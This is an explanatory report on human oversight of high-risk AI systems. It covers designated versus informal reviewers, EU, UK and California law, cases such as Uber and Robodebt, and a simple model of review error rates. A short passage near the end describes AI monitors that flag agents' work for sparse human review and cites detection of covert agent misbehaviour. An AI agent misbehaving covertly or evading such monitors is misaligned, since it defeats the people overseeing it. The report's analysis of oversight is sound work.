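# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems: designated reviewers, informal technical review and the evidence on harm

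## What human oversight of an AI system involves

Human oversight of an AI system means people monitor the system or check its output, and can step in when something goes wrong. Employers use AI to sort job applications, hospitals use it to read scans, and public agencies use it to assess benefit claims. These systems make mistakes, some of which hurt people, and oversight is one of the main safeguards lawmakers and companies rely on.

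Published definitions agree that human oversight has two parts, watching the system and intervening in it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight as the mechanisms through which humans "monitor, validate, intervene in, or override" what an automated system does. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, calls for at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. A person who watches a dashboard but cannot halt the system meets only half of the EDPS definition, as does a person who can halt the system but gets no information about when to do so.

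*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which oversight never arises by accident, because an organisation has to designate people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure. An engineer who looks at a system whenever they happen to think of it therefore provides no oversight. That may be a sensible rule for organisations, but it settles by definition whether casual checking prevents harm, which evidence ought to settle. The wider definition leaves that question open. The paper also treats oversight as effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a useful measure under either definition.

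A fictional employer receives 10,000 job applications a year, or about forty every working day, and screens them with an AI system. The system scores each application against the requirements of the job and either passes it to the hiring team or rejects it. If it were right 99% of the time, it would still get 100 applications a year wrong. Gaube and colleagues work through a similar hiring case, in which an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 percent fit. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which get worse when the applicant's first language is not English. Suitable people can then get low scores for reasons unrelated to the job.

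### The system and its outputs

A reviewer can examine an AI system as a whole or its individual outputs. Review of the whole system starts before release, when someone has to judge whether it works well enough to use. An employer might run a hiring system on last year's applications and compare its choices with those of experienced recruiters. This check needs repeating because the system's performance can drift as the jobs and applicants change. Reviewers check individual outputs while the system is running, one case at a time, to judge, for example, whether an applicant deserved to be rejected.

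The EDPS considers oversight of the running system the most consequential, because the operator can still act before an output takes effect. This is surely right for individual applicants, since even a system that performs very well on average will reject some good people, and an annual audit comes too late to get them an interview. But some faults are visible only across many cases. A recruiter who reads one rejected application cannot tell that the system gives lower scores, on average, to people who speak English as a second language, because finding that pattern requires comparing scores across several hundred applicants. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a developer tracking the tool's performance over many patients and retraining it. They add a compliance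 layer, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a review counts as a check on outputs if the human can intervene before the output takes effect, however many hours or days that takes. Suppose an employer holds all rejections until Friday, and a recruiter reviews the batch before the letters go out. Every applicant in the batch still has that protection. If the recruiter reviews the same batch the following Monday, after the letters have gone, the review mainly improves next week's screening. The employer could still reopen an application, but by then the job may have gone to someone else.

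Neither kind of review replaces the other. AI agents carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so somebody has to assess its behaviour while it works. They also warn that people who look only at outputs will miss errors.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

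In its 2019 ethics guidelines, an expert group set up by the European Commission named three of the ways people can oversee an AI system's decisions. Most later writing uses the group's terms or close variants.

A *human in the loop* approves each output before it takes effect. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of a system that reads applications for social benefits and drafts a decision, which an employee checks and signs. A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. For example, a bank's fraud system might block suspicious payments automatically, but an analyst can review a case and release the money. A *human in command* decides whether to use the system, for what purpose and within what limits, and can suspend it. At the employer with 10,000 applications, this would be whoever chose to screen them with AI and can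 switch the tool off.

A human in the loop and a human on the loop are easy to confuse, since both involve a person looking at outputs. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate, where nothing happens until the person acts, and the second to a switch, where the process runs unless the person acts. They illustrate this with an older scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. The scale treats this as a small step, but if the person is distracted or at lunch, the decision waits at level 5 and goes through at level 6. On this account, a compulsory signature counts as a gate, however routine the signing has become.

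Each position has its own weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), control in the loop is the strongest and the slowest, and under a heavy caseload it turns into rubber-stamping. Supervision on the loop takes fewer resources but depends on sustained attention, which people are bad at. A human "over the loop", the text's term for a position like command, can handle any volume but finds out late about harm to individuals. The text proposes combining the positions according to the stakes. For example, a senior manager approves the system's use, someone monitors it from day to day, and a person signs off individually on the cases that matter most. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary of the 2019 guidelines by the law firm Kramer Levin, observes that human intervention in every decision is in many cases neither possible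 nor necessarily desirable.

Writers do not use the three terms consistently. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) illustrate "human in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety risks in a clinical trial. Under Baum and Laux's test, that researcher may well be "in the loop". Readers can therefore learn little from a company's claim that it keeps "a human in the loop" unless they also know whether an output can take effect without that human.

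Agents make oversight harder still. Many agents do stop to ask for permission, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* slightly overstates the problem when it calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for an agent working through a long task. But users who face one request after another tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, as Mitchell and colleagues describe. These users have to oversee the agent while also using it to get a job done.

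### High-risk systems and the people responsible for them

The importance of human oversight depends on how much harm a system's errors can do. A *high-risk AI system* is one whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Laws draw the boundary in different ways. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, names particular uses, including recruitment. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters. It is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. Software that only schedules interviews or verifies a lawyer's bar membership is not subject to the high-risk rules because it does not affect who is chosen. The fictional employer's system is clearly high-risk.

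Two organisations usually share responsibility for an AI system. Under the legal definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. An employer that buys screening software is a deployer and the software company is the provider, while an employer that builds its own tool is both. Each role controls different parts of oversight. The provider decides what the software displays and whether it has a button for reversing a rejection, and the deployer decides who reviews the cases and how long that person has for each one.

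An *override* is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the system's output. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires high-risk systems to let the people assigned to oversee them disregard, override or reverse an output, and bring the whole system to a safe halt. Assigning these people is a separate legal duty. Reversing a rejection helps one applicant, while stopping the system delays every application, so an organisation might let a junior recruiter reverse rejections but not stop the system.

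Operators who have the power to overrule a system may not use it. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which experimenters have found even in experienced radiologists. The EDPS adds that operators may fear the consequences of overruling a system that turns out to be right, or may feel unqualified to question a calculation they cannot follow. It gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Their agreement does not prove bias, since the tool may often have been right, but it shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a person has made an independent decision or just approved the system's.

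### Harmful incidents and near misses

If oversight is meant to reduce harm, somebody has to count the harm, but there is no agreed definition of what to count. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own working definition includes both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* limits "incident" to actual harm and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to it. Two registers using these different definitions could therefore report quite different numbers of incidents for the same companies over the same year. Wei and Heim also use "hazard" differently, to mean a condition of the system that exists before anything has happened.

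In the plainest usage, a *harmful incident* is an event in which an AI system's operation or failure contributes to actual harm, and a *near miss* is one in which harm could have occurred but someone or something averted it. If the screening system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, that is a harmful incident once the rejection letter goes out, but a near miss if a recruiter notices and reverses the decision first. Good review turns some would-be harmful incidents into near misses. It also finds errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, so an employer with no reviewers might have no incidents on record simply because nobody found them.

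Legal thresholds also exclude many harms. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Rejecting a job applicant because of ethnic origin could qualify as such a breach, but rejecting one because of a misread date on a CV probably would not, even though the applicant loses the job in both cases.

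### Two ways to review the same screening system

Suppose the employer can arrange its review in either of two ways. In the first, the engineer who installed the system sometimes looks at a sample of its decisions, but nobody has assigned this task or set a schedule for it. In the second, the employer trains a recruiter, assigns them to review the system's rejections, and gives them the power to reverse any that are wrong. If rejections wait for the recruiter's confirmation, the recruiter is in the loop. If rejections go out automatically and the recruiter can only reverse them afterwards, the recruiter is on the loop.

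The recruiter in the second arrangement knows what a good application looks like, concentrates on rejections (the engineer's sample may contain few of them) and can correct a mistake without asking anyone. This makes the arrangement look safer, but it may not be. Rejections arrive every day and most are presumably correct, so a tired recruiter may start to confirm them without checking properly. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, so some reversals will be wrong. The engineer's review is haphazard, but it can lead to a lasting repair. An engineer who finds that the software misreads a certain file format can fix the fault for every later applicant, whereas the recruiter would have to catch each affected application separately.

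The arrangements also differ in who does the checking, what training they have, how many decisions they see, when they see them and what they may change. If the employer moved from the first to the second and wrongful rejections fell, the cause might be the formal assignment, the recruiter's expertise or simply the larger number of applications that a person had read. Does the second arrangement prevent more harm than the first, and under what conditions?

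## Designated reviewers and informal technical review compared

An employer that has "assigned a recruiter to review rejections" might have given a trained person two free hours a day and the power to reverse decisions, or it might only have put a name on a form. Comparing this arrangement with an engineer's occasional checks therefore requires knowing how much training, time and authority each reviewer has.

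A *designated reviewer* is a person whom an organisation has formally assigned, by name or by role, to oversee a system. The assignment alone makes someone a designated reviewer, even if the organisation does not provide what they need to do the job, such as skill, time and authority.

### The parts of designation

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act, which will not apply before December 2027, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 14(4) requires providers to enable those people to override and stop the system, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves oddly. The two articles depend on each other, since the ability to stop a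 system achieves little if staff need a director's permission to use it.

Independence from the builders and a record of the review appear in neither article, but both turn out to matter in practice.

| Part | What it means for a recruiter who reviews rejections | Articles 14(4) and 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned duty | The job description includes the review | Required |
| Competence | The recruiter can recognise a good application | Required |
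| Training | The recruiter knows how the software scores applicants and where it tends to fail | Required |
| Authority | The recruiter can reverse a rejection | Required |
| Support and time | Someone covers the recruiter's other work during the review | Support required, time not mentioned |
| Independence | The recruiter did not build the software | Not required |
| Record | The recruiter notes what they checked and why they agreed or disagreed | Not required |

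Competence and training are separate because a person can know the work without knowing the system. An experienced recruiter may judge applications well without knowing that the software handles two-column CVs poorly. The EDPS recommends that training include cases in which the system failed, because research has shown that seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias. It also suggests telling reviewers which kind of error does more damage. A missed breast cancer may be fatal, for example, whereas a wrongly blocked bank payment annoys a customer.

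"Support" arguably includes time, but a deployer could read it to mean little more than a manual and a helpdesk. The EDPS treats time as a separate requirement and notes that the amount needed depends on the judgement involved. Deciding whether a photograph shows a traffic offence takes longer than checking that it shows someone driving. At the employer, a recruiter can quickly see whether the software misread a date, but needs longer to decide whether six years of running a charity shop counts as the management experience the job requires.

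Independence matters because people who built a system have reasons to think well of it. Article 14 comes closest to requiring independence in its rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. According to the European Commission's text, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless this is disproportionate under EU or national law in policing, migration, border control or asylum. Both people could still come from the team that built the system. The EDPS describes a proposal by Laux that would go further by rotating oversight roles, so that reviewers do not grow too close to the provider or to their own institution.

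However, independent reviewers achieve little if they have no authority. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power over how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs, normally for at least six months. A log may show that someone clicked "confirm" at 10:42, but probably not whether they read the application first. For high-stakes systems, *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends a field in which reviewers justify each decision in their own words. This would help, although a tired reviewer can paste the same sentence every time.

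Neither article sets the number of outputs a reviewer must see, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer that assigned a highly qualified recruiter to read ten rejections a year might therefore still satisfy Article 26(2), although under Article 14(3) oversight should be proportionate to the risk.

### What informal technical review offers

*Informal technical review* is checking by developers or other technical staff who have no assigned duty, set procedure or required record. One advantage is the reviewer's knowledge of the system. If thirty rejected applicants all have an empty education field, the engineer who installed the CV-screening software will probably suspect the file reader long before anyone in recruitment does, and can often repair it the same afternoon. Informal review also costs almost nothing, and an engineer following a hunch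 may look in places that a written procedure leaves out.

The main weakness of informal technical review is that nobody has to do it. If the engineer goes on leave or gets busy with another project, the checking stops, and nobody notices because nobody was expecting a report. This can easily happen around a software update, when engineers have the least time and new faults are most likely to appear.

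Engineers who check their own system are judging their own work. An engineer who decided that hiring software should mark down gaps in employment may conclude that the rule is working properly when the software rejects a parent returning to work, while a recruiter might see a good candidate. Even an open-minded engineer may not know what makes a good candidate. Engineers may also lack permission to reverse a rejection, although they have the technical means.

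Informal review usually leaves no record. If a rejected applicant complains in March, the employer cannot establish whether anyone reviewed January's decisions or what they found.

The EDPS recommends reviewing samples that represent the different groups of people affected, checking more where the system's confidence is low or the risk is high, and having a way to pass findings to the people who update the system. An engineer who casually opens whichever applications are at the top of the list follows neither of the first two recommendations. But the engineer may well be better at getting findings to the people who can fix the software than a recruiter, whose report could wait weeks in a queue.

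### When a formal review changes nothing

A *nominal review* takes place on paper but could not change the outcome, because the reviewer lacks the time, skill, information or authority. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an organisation can keep human review in name while losing the ability to scrutinise the system's recommendations.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. The services designated client advisers to supervise the system and gave them formal authority to override its classifications. But the EDPS reports that the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

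A review can therefore be effective or ineffective whether or not the reviewer is designated, and all four combinations occur. In the table below, a review counts as effective if the reviewer has enough time, skill, information and authority to recognise a wrong output and get it changed before it does harm. Such a reviewer will still miss some errors.

| | Effective | Nominal |
|---|---|---|
| **Designated** | A trained recruiter reads each rejected application in full before the letters go out, and reverses the wrong decisions | Polish advisers supervise a profiling system, but managers discourage them from overriding it |
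| **Informal** | An engineer happens to notice that the software misreads a file format, and repairs it before Friday's letters | An engineer glances at a chart of average scores, which could not reveal a wrongly rejected applicant |

Organisations often assume that a review is effective because it is formal. The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, and most of them are versions of this one. Two concern the technology: that the system will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a person when it meets something unusual. Seven concern the way people and systems work together:

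- automation leaves human judgement unaffected
- a decision is not automated if a human supervises the system
- the operator has the authority to decide
- a human and a machine together do better than either alone
- the operator has working tools for overriding the system
- explanations of the system's output improve oversight
- oversight can make up for a system's defects

The remaining three concern the operators, who supposedly know what to do, can do it, and have what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to protect the people affected.

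A careful employer could deal with several of these assumptions by supplying the missing parts of designation. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges who used a tool to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and better training is an obvious remedy. Other assumptions are harder to correct. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, simple explanations attached to wrong recommendations were associated with less accurate choices, so a provider that adds explanations to help reviewers may mislead them. Even a well-supported reviewer cannot be relied on to make up for the faults of a system that should never have been put into use.

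Article 26(2) also does not address reviewers' motives, which mattered in Australia's Robodebt system. Between 2016 and 2019, Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override the system, but management's targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued, and many processed notices without proper review. More competence or training would probably have changed little while the targets stayed in place.

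An organisation may also designate a reviewer simply because a named person is convenient to blame. The EDPS compares blaming the reviewer to citing "pilot error" in aviation, a label that can hide poor training, bad interfaces and commercial pressure. When a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS recommends asking why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage.

### How the law identifies token involvement

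Unlike the AI Act, data protection law attaches consequences to decisions made without real human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, with some exceptions, fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary in Dutch, explains that under European guidelines a company cannot avoid this prohibition by paying someone to click "approve". The human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it.

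The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber on 4 April 2023. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software flagged suspicious behaviour, and according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the earlier proceedings, two risk-team employees then had to agree before Uber removed a driver. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that internal protocols instructed these employees to consider facts beyond the software's information. On paper this was a strong arrangement, with an assigned duty, a written procedure, the power to decide and a second reviewer.

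The court nevertheless found that three of the four decisions were fully automated, overturning the lower court on this point. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible enough for the court.

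The judges found that Uber had failed to show that its risk team did more than rubber-stamp the three cases, but they did not establish that the team had rubber-stamped them. A company can cite an interview afterwards, though an interview does not prove that anyone weighed the evidence carefully. The record was the part of designation that Uber most needed, and Article 26(2) does not mention it.

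Under the Amsterdam ruling, a company that adds a modest but genuine human review may owe the affected person less information than before. The drivers wanted an explanation of the decisions, but the court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision, and prefers a broader reading that the Austrian data protection authority has adopted.

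In a linked case the same day, the court also ruled against the ride-hailing company Ola, whose drivers wanted information about their "fraud probability score", among other things. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of that case gives the same standard, that monitoring of decisions must be meaningful and more than a token act.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations for suspected fraud and low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that worked on the case, cites "the complete absence of human intervention". The 2023 ruling, by contrast, concerned reviewers whose work Uber could not demonstrate. Uber will appeal the fine, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

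In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Hennis (2026) concludes from the fine that employers who buy their software cannot substitute the supplier's tests for their own review, because the GDPR duty falls on the organisation that makes the decision about the person. Hennis also proposes that reviewers should disagree with the system often enough to show that they can. This proposal needs care, because a reviewer should almost always agree with a system that is right 99% of the time.

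#### The United Kingdom

UK law now differs from the EU's. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026, so automated decisions that were banned with exceptions are now generally allowed with safeguards. Human involvement still matters, because the safeguards apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", and some of those decisions remain restricted.

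The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what "meaningful" requires in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
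- take account of the relevant data and factors

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and wants organisations to record how the human took part. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing or building the system does not count either, because that happens before any decision about a particular person. The ICO published the text for consultation in March 2026, so the details may change.

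The fictional employer's engineer would fail this test both as a builder and as an occasional checker. The recruiter would pass only under some versions of the second arrangement. If rejections go out automatically and the recruiter reverses mistakes afterwards, the involvement comes too late. In its findings on recruitment, the ICO also states that human involvement must cover every candidate, "not just those who score highly". Many employers might naturally have people read only the applications that the software has passed, so software alone would decide to reject the others.

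In the draft impact assessment accompanying the guidance, the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

#### California

California has a shorter test in its privacy regulations, whose approval the California Privacy Protection Agency announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). According to the National Law Review, a human is involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse that output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business has decided without human involvement and the rules on automated decisions apply, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. Those rules include disclosures and opt-out procedures, according to the law firm Skadden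 (2025). The regulations began to take effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

Under this definition, anyone with the right knowledge and authority can provide the human involvement, whether or not the business has formally assigned them. Designation matters after the decision, when someone appeals. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a business can gain an exemption from some consumer rights if it designates a human reviewer for appeals who can interpret the output and change the decision. Appeals help only people who know that something went wrong and complain, so they are a much weaker safeguard than review before the decision.

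#### The parliamentary committee's proposal

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights would set a stricter standard. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's September 2026 report as finding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee argues that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. The committee's report makes recommendations to the government and does not change the law.

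Independence here means independence from the system's output, not from its builders. A recruiter who had no part in making the software can still let a score of 12 out of 100 influence how they read an application. One remedy, which the EDPS also describes, is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's. This uses up much of the time that the employer hoped to save by automating.

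### Hard cases

A manager who signs 300 outputs an hour has twelve seconds for each. That may be enough to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but it is too little to read the file on a benefit claim. Reviewing benefit decisions at that pace is nominal, even if the manager is a designated reviewer with full authority and every signature leaves a record. It would probably also fail the British and Californian tests, because both expect the reviewer to consider relevant information and not only the system's answer.

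The employer might instead build its own screening tool and name the lead developer as its overseer. The developer is then a designated reviewer, and Article 26(2) does not prevent the appointment if they have the competence, training, authority and support. The ICO's draft would not count the work of building the tool, but it could count the developer's review of individual applications. The problem is that a developer who reports a high error rate is reporting their own failure. The employer could reduce this problem by adding a recruiter who judges the same cases without seeing the developer's decisions. The EDPS describes such parallel review as a way to stop one person's judgement from influencing the other's. Replacing the developer might be a mistake, since nobody else knows the tool's faults as well.

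An engineer who approves a colleague's change to the screening software is harder to classify. Many teams assign a reviewer to each change, require approval before it goes live and record who approved it, so the review is formal. But the engineer is reviewing code and may never look at a single applicant, so they are a designated reviewer of the code and at most an informal reviewer of the hiring decisions it produces. If an AI system wrote the change, the code is itself an AI output, and the engineer who must approve it is a human in the loop. Whether that review is effective depends on how much of the code the engineer reads and understands.

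A doctor who uses a diagnostic tool and is the only person checking it fits neither arrangement well. A doctor's professional duty to patients differs from an assigned duty to oversee software. If the hospital's procedures require the treating doctor to confirm every AI finding, they designate the doctor by role. If the hospital only installs the tool, the doctor is not a designated reviewer and, as a clinician, is not doing informal technical review either.

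The supplier of an AI system may assume that doctors are catching its errors. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, and the EDPS reports that its providers relied on oncologists to notice them. Many of the oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. A hospital could designate all its doctors as reviewers with one line in its procedures, but they would still need time in each appointment to question the tool's recommendations.

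## How the amount of oversight can be measured

*Oversight intensity* is the amount of effective human checking a system gets. Hours worked are a poor measure, because a recruiter can spend two hours either glancing at 400 job applications or reading 40 properly.

### The dimensions of oversight intensity

| Dimension | What it means for a recruiter who checks a screening system |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of the system's decisions that the recruiter reads |
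| Time per case | The minutes available for each application |
| Number of reviewers | How many people read the same application |
| Independence | Whether they judge it without seeing each other's conclusions, or the system's |
| Timing | Whether they read it before or after the rejection letter goes out |
| Skill | Whether they can recognise a good application and know where the software fails |
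| Authority | Whether they can reverse the decision themselves |

Coverage, the share of cases a person reads, is the easiest dimension to count, but an overall figure can hide which cases go unread. If the software passed 3,000 of 10,000 applicants and a manager read only those, coverage would be 30% overall but zero among the rejections, so the manager would miss every wrongly rejected candidate. The ICO often saw signs that the employers it examined were reviewing only the applicants the software had passed.

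Low coverage may also be deliberate, because software can select what people read. At the AI company Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from these figures that people see at most 0.0001% of the agents' activity there. Whether this is enough oversight depends largely on how well the monitors choose the 50 records.

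Time and skill affect whether a reviewer spots an error. Gaube and colleagues divide spotting an error into three steps: the reviewer has to receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Small losses at each step add up. If a recruiter's screen shows the relevant evidence for 90% of wrong decisions, and the recruiter notices it in 85% of those cases and interprets it correctly in 80% of the cases they notice, they recognise only about 61% of the errors.

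Once a reviewer has detected an error, their ability to correct it depends on timing and authority. A recruiter who spots a wrongful rejection after the job has gone to someone else can no longer undo the rejection.

### A simple model of review

A short formula can combine these dimensions. It uses five quantities:

- *e*, the error rate: the share of the system's outputs that are wrong
- *c*, the coverage: the share of outputs that a human reviews
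- *d*, the detection rate: the share of wrong outputs under review that the reviewer recognises as wrong
- *a*, the chance that someone corrects a detected error
- *f*, the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct output under review

Time, skill and independence mainly change *d* and *f*, while timing and authority mainly change *a*.

Review puts a wrong output right only if someone reads it, recognises the error and gets it corrected, which has a probability of *c·d·a*. The share of outputs that were wrong and stay wrong is therefore *e*(1 − *c·d·a*). Reviewers also make new errors. Correct outputs are a share 1 − *e* of the total, and reviewers read a share *c* of them and spoil a share *f* of what they read. Adding the two gives:

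errors per output after review = *e*(1 − *c·d·a*) + (1 − *e*)·*c·f*

Without review, the figure would just be *e*. Review therefore reduces errors only if the errors it corrects outnumber the ones it adds:

*e·d·a* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

Coverage multiplies both sides of this condition equally, so it cancels out. Reading more outputs only makes the effect of the review larger, so if a reviewer introduces more errors than they correct, greater coverage means more errors.

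This example uses illustrative numbers for the fictional employer with 10,000 applications a year. The engineer who checks informally reads 20% of the decisions, recognises half of the errors among them, gets half of those corrected and wrongly changes 0.5% of the correct decisions. The designated recruiter reads all acceptances and rejections, recognises 60% of the errors, corrects 90% of those and wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions.

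| System's error rate | Reviewer | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Engineer | 500 | 25 | 10 | 485 |
| 5% | Recruiter | 500 | 270 | 95 | 325 |
| 1% | Engineer | 100 | 5 | 10 | 105 |
| 1% | Recruiter | 100 | 54 | 99 | 145 |

When the system is wrong 5% of the time, the recruiter prevents many more errors than the engineer. When it is wrong 1% of the time, the same recruiter, working just as carefully, adds more errors than they prevent, because only 100 decisions are wrong and the recruiter can mistakenly change any of the 9,900 correct ones. The errors prevented and added are equal when the system's error rate is about 1.8% for the recruiter and about 2% for the engineer. At 1%, the engineer does less damage than the recruiter, mostly because the engineer reads less.

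The model treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Rejecting a good applicant may well be worse than interviewing an unsuitable one. At the 1% error rate, the recruiter's review would still be worthwhile if the errors it corrected were, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it added. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people work with AI, applies similar reasoning to how much evidence a checker should want before changing something. The checker should want more evidence when errors are rare or false alarms have serious consequences, and less when missed errors have serious consequences.

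The model also leaves out lasting repairs, which are the engineer's main strength. If a single fault in the file reader causes 200 of the 500 errors and the engineer fixes it in the first week of the year, about 300 errors remain. That is fewer than the recruiter leaves after reading all 10,000 applications.

### Haste and selective review

The recruiter needs two hours a day to review 40 applications at three minutes each. If a manager cuts this to one hour and the faster pace halves the detection rate to 30%, the recruiter corrects only 135 of the 500 errors and still introduces 95 new ones, so 460 remain. Coverage is still 100%, but the review has lost more than three quarters of its benefit.

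The recruiter would do better to spend that hour reading half the applications at the old pace, which would leave about 413 errors. Choosing the half where errors are most likely, perhaps the cases where the software was least certain, would be better still. If that half contained 80% of the errors, about 330 would remain, almost as few as if the recruiter had read every application carefully.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also argues that, with a fixed number of human hours, reviewing every action an AI agent takes does not guarantee that people catch more. It cites a single comparison, at one setting, in which sending selected cases to humans improved detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15 percent over blanket review at the same rate of false alarms. Selection also needs a low rate of false alarms, because if 1 percent of 100,000 harmless actions trigger a flag, people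 have 1,000 useless cases to read.

Detection can also decline during a shift even if nobody cuts the time reviewers have. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings.

Growth in the system's use has much the same effect as a cut in reviewers' hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that receive large volumes of AI-written submissions, shows that if volume keeps growing and review hours do not, either the share of cases admitted to review falls towards zero or the backlog grows without limit. If the employer's applications doubled to eighty a day, the recruiter could read half of them, spend ninety seconds on each, or fall another forty behind every day. If the employer does not choose one of these, the recruiter will probably spend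 ninety seconds on each application, because managers can see a backlog but not skimming.

### When a second reviewer helps

Adding a second reviewer catches more errors only if the two reviewers miss different ones. If two recruiters each catch 60% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 60% of what the first missed, and together they catch 84%. If both miss the same errors, perhaps because both trust the software's score, they still catch only 60%.

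*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that different language models caught surprisingly different errors in scientific papers, so combining them was a good strategy. Two recruiters who have the same training and see the same screen may overlap more in the errors they catch.

A second person can also change correct decisions to wrong ones. If either recruiter can change a decision alone and their mistakes are unrelated, the system with a 5% error rate ends the year with about 311 errors, only 14 fewer than with one recruiter. If they miss the same errors but wrongly change different correct decisions, the total is 419, more than with one recruiter.

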